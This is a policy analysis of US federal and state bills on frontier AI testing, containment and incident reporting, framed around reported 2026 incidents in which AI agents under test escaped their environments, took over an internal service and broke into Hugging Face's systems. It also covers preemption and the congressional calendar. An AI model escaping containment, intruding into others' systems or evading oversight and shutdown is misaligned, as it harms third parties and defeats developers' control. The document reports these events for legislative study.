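The Senate has produced more outlines than bills on this subject. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, has published a framework under which developers would promptly report material incidents, including loss of control over autonomous agents and the failure of critical safeguards. Because it names agents, the framework fits the events of July more closely than the FRONTIER Act, which leaves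 "loss of control" undefined. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposes a SAFE AI Act that would create a NIST-led process for testing and verifying models. It would also ban software meant to bypass AI safety controls, a provision that would need careful drafting because testers remove safeguards for legitimate reasons.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would let victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. Trahan's CLAIM Act is a similar bill in the House. Neither bill specifies how to build a sandbox, but liability for break-ins would give companies a reason to build a good one. The drawback is that victims would first have to find out whose agent was responsible, which Hugging Face did not yet know when it called the FBI.

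The furthest-reaching proposal, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress created an agency to protect the public. One criterion in its definition of superintelligence is the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation, which several models demonstrated this summer. A pause would prevent some dangerous tests because the models would not be built, but it would not set rules for testing existing models.

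Several narrower House bills deal with information. One is the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Moran introduced on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). It would give developers of models designated by Commerce seven days to report dangerous activity. Reportable incidents include attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. For the most serious cases, Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours.

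In August, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, announced a bill that would have NIST's testing centre, then called CAISI, track how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves. Whitesides cited models breaking out of their test environments. But MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports that companies could still decline the tests.

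Gottheimer and Lawler's other bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, aims to help businesses and federal agencies detect and stop dangerous agents inside their own networks, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). NIST would write the standards. The bill might have helped the two organisations that had not noticed Anthropic's models, but it puts no duty on the laboratory the agents come from.

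Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer also released an outline in November. It imposes no duties, and neither do the plans of Cantwell and Warner, which have not been introduced as bills.

### The three main bills compared

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model that cost over $100 million in computing | Developers of "covered foundation models", which Commerce would define |
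| Duty to test | Large developers assess their own models for catastrophic risk | None | Yes, the NSA reviews each model before release |
| Duty to contain during tests | None stated; regulations could add one | None; a duty to be able to shut models down | None reported |
| Reporting | 72 hours after a critical safety incident; regular reports on internal use | 15 days after a covered incident, with an exemption for testing | Information on training, safety tests and deployment plans before release |
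| Highest civil penalty | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an order | No figure reported |
| Latest step | Referred to two House committees on 23 July; Trahan reworking it in November | Introduced on 23 July | Introduced on 10 November and referred to two House committees |

The conditions attached to the penalties matter more than their size, because even a fine of $20 million a day deters nobody if the law exempts the event.

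### The July breach under each bill

Suppose each bill had been in full force by May 2026, with its regulations finished and OpenAI covered.

If the FRONTIER Act had been in force before the break-in, OpenAI would have had a published framework, an annual audit and a verifier with access to its systems. The verifier might have asked why an agent had internet access in late May. It probably would not have found the software flaw that let the agents out in July, because nobody knew about it. But it could have objected to a framework that let staff restart hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a shared service.

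The Kill Switch Act would have required OpenAI to be able to stop its models. OpenAI largely had this ability already, although it found one version of the research models still running after reporting that all of them had been shut down. A tested switch might have caught that version. But the main failure in June and early July was that people who could have stopped the tests decided not to.

Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, before its restricted launch on 26 June. The 30-day review would have started by 27 May and ended before the alert of 27 June. The NSA might have learned how good Sol was at hacking, and its recommendations would have concerned what customers could do with Sol. The other model, a research prototype never due for release, would have needed no review.

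**During the break-in**, the reporting deadlines make a real difference. The table counts them from 5 July, when OpenAI found the takeover of its internal service, and from 19 July, when it discovered its connection to the Hugging Face attack of 11 to 13 July. The table includes Moran's reporting bill because that bill's deadline falls between the others.

| Bill | Due if the clock started on 5 July | Due if it started on 19 July |
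|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | 8 July | 22 July |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 12 July | 26 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act, if the testing exemption did not apply | 20 July | 3 August |

Only the FRONTIER Act could have gotten a report to officials before the attack, and only if OpenAI had accepted on 5 July that it had lost control of its agents. The company says its incident leaders did not yet understand what the agents' messages meant, so it might have concluded in good faith that it had nothing to report.

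Even a prompt report alone would not have stopped the tests. Commerce could have demanded a special assessment from the verifier, but it would barely have begun within three days. Officials could have issued an emergency order only if they saw an internal outage as a sign of imminent catastrophe. Homeland Security could have ordered a shutdown only if it decided that the events fell outside "structured testing", and on 5 July the agents were still acting inside OpenAI's own systems. No reported provision of the American AI Security Act would have given the NSA power over a test in progress.

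OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public about the break-in within two days of its discovery, sooner than any of these bills would have required a report. The bills would mainly have changed who investigated. OpenAI chose its outside reviewers, who had six days for their review. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could have ordered an assessment by a licensed verifier with a legal right to the records. Under the Kill Switch Act, Commerce could have used subpoenas, and if it had issued an order, inspectors would have had to check that OpenAI obeyed it. The NSA would have seen the company's next model before release.

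Google kept its models' break-ins quiet for about two months. If the break-ins counted as a loss of control, the FRONTIER Act would have given Google 72 hours to report them to the Commerce Department. Google could argue that it had not lost control because the models stopped on their own, and the bill doesn't specify whether that counts as control.

The reports would go to the government. If a developer's model broke into a company's systems, neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Kill Switch Act would require the developer to tell that company.

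## Could Congress pass such a law before 2027, and what stands in the way?

Congress has about two scheduled weeks of work left in 2026, and none of the three main House bills on frontier developers has had a reported committee vote. A containment duty could still become law this month if party leaders added it to a must-pass bill, most likely the annual defence bill, which will probably carry new limits on chip exports. Even with more time, Congress would have to settle an older dispute over whether a federal AI law should override state laws.

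### The days and steps that remain

Both chambers returned from Thanksgiving on 30 November with less than three weeks scheduled, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026). A few days later, Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) counted just over two weeks, so the last scheduled day is around 18 December. That leaves at most ten weekdays from Monday 7 December. Lawmakers have talked about staying through Christmas, but they threaten this almost every year to force compromises and rarely do it.

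Federal funding runs out after 11 December. According to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, another stopgap spending law looks inevitable, but some Democrats will not support one unless it restricts money for the war in Iran. On 3 December the betting site Polymarket put the odds of a shutdown by 12 December at 17.5%, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). Republicans also want to finish a farm bill and confirm about 195 civilian nominees before they lose their majorities. One nominee would run CISA, the agency that would write the rules under the AI Kill Switch Act.

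The new Congress convenes at noon on 3 January 2027. Bills that the old Congress has not passed lapse at that point, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. Before then, a bill such as the FRONTIER Act would need to get through four steps:

1. **Committee.** Two House committees would have to approve the bill, or the House leadership would have to bypass them.
2. **House vote.** A simple majority is enough under the ordinary procedure. A faster procedure needs two-thirds and allows no amendments.
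3. **Senate vote.** Most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so some Democrats have to agree. The Senate must also pass the same text as the House.
4. **The president.** He can sign the bill, veto it or do nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays.

If the president does nothing and Congress is still in session, the bill becomes law. A bill that reached him on 18 December would become law this way at the end of 30 December. If Congress had adjourned for good, his inaction would kill the bill, and lawmakers could not override him.

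Even if signed in December, the bills as written would not bind developers before 2027, because the FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write the main regulations and the Kill Switch Act gives them 90. To meet that date, a law would have to state the containment duty in its own text and take effect immediately.

Congress can still move fast when a deal is ready, but the AI bills have neither an agreed text nor the president's backing. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) reports that the Senate voted to advance a large bill on environmental permits on 9 November and passed it on 19 November, and that the House approved it on 1 December. That took 22 days, which would just fit between 7 December and the end of the year. But Senate negotiators had worked on that bill throughout the two-year Congress and had released a compromise text in September,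 and President Trump strongly supported it.

### The defence bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act, the law that sets Pentagon policy, every year for more than half a century. Lawmakers often attach other measures to it because they expect it to pass. The export control statute that Commerce used against Anthropic in June became law that way in 2018, as did a law organising federal AI research in the defence bill for 2021. Trump vetoed the 2021 bill on 23 December 2020, and the Senate completed the override on 1 January 2021. If this year's bill were vetoed and overridden on the same dates, a containment law attached to it would not be enacted until 1 January 2027.

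This year's defence bill is in more trouble than usual. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). That version includes the SAVE America Act, a contested measure on voter eligibility (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) ranks the spending total as the hardest issue, followed by Iran. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, expects Congress to settle the bill and the Pentagon's budget together (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). Jewish Insider reports that some key lawmakers fear the bill will fail for the first time in decades. Negotiators have considered attaching it to the stopgap spending law, but some appropriations leaders oppose the idea.

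The AI provisions reported so far concern chips. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, became the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to add three chip bills to the final package, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months and limit Chinese companies' remote access to such chips.
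- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would further restrict the chipmaking tools that foreign companies can sell to China.

None of these measures, as described, would require a laboratory to isolate a model during a test. Neither Eastland nor Lau and colleagues mention any requirement in the package to test or contain models. Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, so it could still contain a smaller provision, such as one on how the Pentagon tests the models it buys. That might bind the Pentagon and its contractors, but not developers in general.

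The chip bills show how quickly the politics can change. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from the defence bill. On 29 October 2026, The New York Times reported that a former executive at one of Nvidia's large customers was a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The resulting scandal led both parties to push for tighter controls, and Scott gave his approval five weeks after the report.

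The July break-ins also caused a scandal, but they have not led to a comparable agreement on containment. One reason is that the chip bills already existed and the relevant leaders had months to negotiate them. The bills are also aimed mainly at China, while a containment duty would fall on American laboratories. A clause requiring developers to keep models under test out of other people's systems could fit in a paragraph, but it would be hard to get every leader with a say over the package to accept it within days.

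### What the states already require

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, or that Congress bars states from regulating a subject at all. It matters in this debate because California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier developers and Congress has not. The California and New York laws show how much of a company's own testing such laws can cover.

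California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks.

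SB 53 therefore affects internal testing indirectly. It doesn't require a company to isolate its tests, but a company that promises isolation in its framework has to keep that promise. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, so OpenAI probably did not have to report the Hugging Face breach on that basis. The breach might have qualified under another category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

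New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version largely follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The largest developers already have to plan for both laws, although neither is federal. A federal statute that overrode these laws without adding an equivalent duty could leave the companies with fewer obligations than they have now.

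### Four attempts at preemption

Congress has been arguing about whether to block state AI laws since at least July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. House leaders considered adding preemption to the defence bill that December but gave up. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

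An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade judges to strike such laws down or states to change them. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such authority. Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker version in May, after xAI and the Justice Department sued. The lawsuits may have contributed to that decision, but no court had ruled by then on whether the federal government was right.

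The proposals in Congress have become narrower since the Senate vote.

| Proposal | What it would do to state law | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | Block state AI laws for ten years | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Freeze state AI laws for three years | Its sponsors turned one part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act |
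| FRONTIER Act, Section 9(b), July 2026 | Bar new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | In committee |
| Trahan's outline, 19 November 2026 | Displace only state laws that protect the public less than the federal law | Full text not released |

Section 9(b) leaves many state laws in place, including general laws, protections for minors and rules for people who use AI systems. A state law requiring companies to isolate their tests might also survive, because isolation is not obviously a matter of transparency, auditing or reporting, though a developer would probably argue that the section preempts it.

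Trahan's change is called floor preemption because the federal law sets a minimum that states may exceed. It could be difficult to apply, as the deadlines for reporting incidents show. The FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours. New York's deadline is the same, so both could remain in force. California's ordinary 15-day deadline is weaker and would be preempted, but its 24-hour deadline for the most urgent cases is stricter and would remain.

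A judge would also have to compare the incidents that each law covers. A state law might allow more time for reporting but cover many more escapes, and it isn't obvious which law would protect the public better. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which law is "more protective". Congress could reduce the problem by clearly directing judges to compare the laws one duty at a time.

Obernolte had not endorsed the change by late November. The disagreement is about the purpose of the original bargain, in which developers would accept federal duties in exchange for relief from state duties on the same subjects. With a federal floor, they would take on the federal duties and could still face stricter ones in California or New York.

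### One national standard or fifty

The technology industry's main argument for preemption is that differing state laws are expensive to follow. State lawmakers introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the group estimates preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from companies adopting AI faster.

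That figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what a few laws on frontier developers would cost. At a Washington panel on 1 December, the group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a good reason to be careful with laws on ordinary AI products, but it applies less to laws on models trained with 10²⁶ operations, because very few small businesses train them.

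The case for a single standard is stronger for containment. A laboratory cannot sensibly run the same test under two incompatible sandbox designs. An agent that escapes can reach a victim in any state within seconds. Federal agencies also have classified knowledge of cyber threats that state officials usually lack.

The states reply that they acted because Congress did not. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge state laws in court. One signatory was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who has since beaten a sitting state senator in a primary. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at the December panel. Within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, developers disclosed a kind of failure that few existing laws had anticipated, so a long freeze could be harmful.

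Fiefia accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, told the same panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them in national law. Courts could then handle ordinary conflicts between federal and state law.

These positions leave room for a narrow federal containment rule. Some opponents of preemption might support a bill that dealt only with isolating tests and left state transparency laws alone. But that bill would give the industry no relief from those laws, which is the main thing sponsors can trade for support. In practice, containment has been part of a larger negotiation in which the two sides disagree more about state law than about how to isolate tests.

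### The president's position

Trump opposes regulation that he thinks would slow American companies in competing with Chinese ones, and the White House has also opposed state rules written by Republicans. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On 12 February, the White House told a Republican leader in the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

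The Utah bill did not require containment, and its duties were lighter than the FRONTIER Act's. Because the administration objects to separate state rules, it could oppose that bill and accept a federal law without contradiction. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The accord that Trump signed in September also states that turning the companies' promises into law may make sense.

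The president might therefore sign a modest federal containment duty if it came with broad preemption of state laws. A bill that only set a federal minimum and let states go further would leave out the part of the deal his administration has pursued most consistently. He would also have little reason to hurry, because the companies have until the end of January to meet the accord's first deadlines, and he can argue that the voluntary approach needs time to work.

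Competition with China gives lawmakers a reason to restrict an American company's sales through the chip bills, but it also gives opponents of domestic rules, such as a containment duty, a reason to leave American laboratories alone. A member of Congress can hold both views, so the success of the chip bills is weak evidence of how many members would vote for a containment law.

### Committees and companies

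The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees, and other AI bills fall under the homeland security, defence or banking committees. Each has its own expertise and claim to the subject. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who wanted a joint committee on AI, lost the contest for Democratic leader on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not said where he stands on a joint committee.

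A special panel could bring together testing, cybersecurity and export control, all of which the July breach involved. It could also spend months hiring staff and arguing about its powers. Either way, it would come too late for 2026.

Companies and advocacy groups are divided as well. OpenAI called in September for mandatory national rules, which weakens the claim that the industry opposes all regulation. But "national" rules can mean strict federal duties or a light standard that replaces state laws, and companies that support the phrase may disagree over the text of a bill. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act in July.

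The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the sponsors' June compromise draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labour. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stronger duties might win over that group but lose the support of some companies. Trahan seems to have accepted that risk in making the November changes.

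### What the November elections change

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. As of 1 December, they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. From 3 January they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. If Obernolte still objects to Trahan's version, she will be able to seek a House vote on it without his support, and Politico has reported that she may do so.

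The House will also gain Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law as a state legislator. Crowell & Moring report that he wants federal safety requirements with fines and independently verified standards. Maggie Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised an early hearing on AI risks, according to MeriTalk. She urged Congress to legislate quickly after federal investigators got four popular AI services to provide information useful for an attack. A containment rule would not prevent people from misusing a product in this way, so Congress could pass safety legislation in 2027 that doesn't cover containment.

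The new chairs can hold hearings and subpoena records of tests without the president's agreement. WilmerHale expects them to question CAISI about its changed mission and how recent changes in leadership and staffing affect its capacity and independence. An investigation could produce a public record of how often agents have escaped. Lawmakers now have to piece that together from companies' disclosures.

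The president can still veto bills after the elections. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Based on the 1 December count, Democrats would need at least 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if they all voted together. They would also be four votes short of the 60 that most Senate bills need to reach a final vote. A Democratic House could pass a strict containment bill in its first weeks, but the bill would still need Republican support to become law.

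In 2027 the Democratic majority will control the drafting of the defence and spending bills. Its best way around a veto may be to add a containment duty to one of them, the route the chip bills are taking now. Trump would then have to accept the duty or reject money and policies he wants.

In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. The question combined the two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, so many voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. The poll result gives lawmakers a reason to take up AI, but it doesn't show what voters think about testing.

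The result also changes the bargaining in December. Republicans who want broad preemption have their best chance now, while they still control the agenda, and could offer a containment duty in exchange. Democrats have less reason to accept, because in a month they can write the first draft themselves and keep the stricter state laws. New York's law will also be in force by then. A Democrat who thinks another serious escape is likely before spring might still prefer a weaker rule now.
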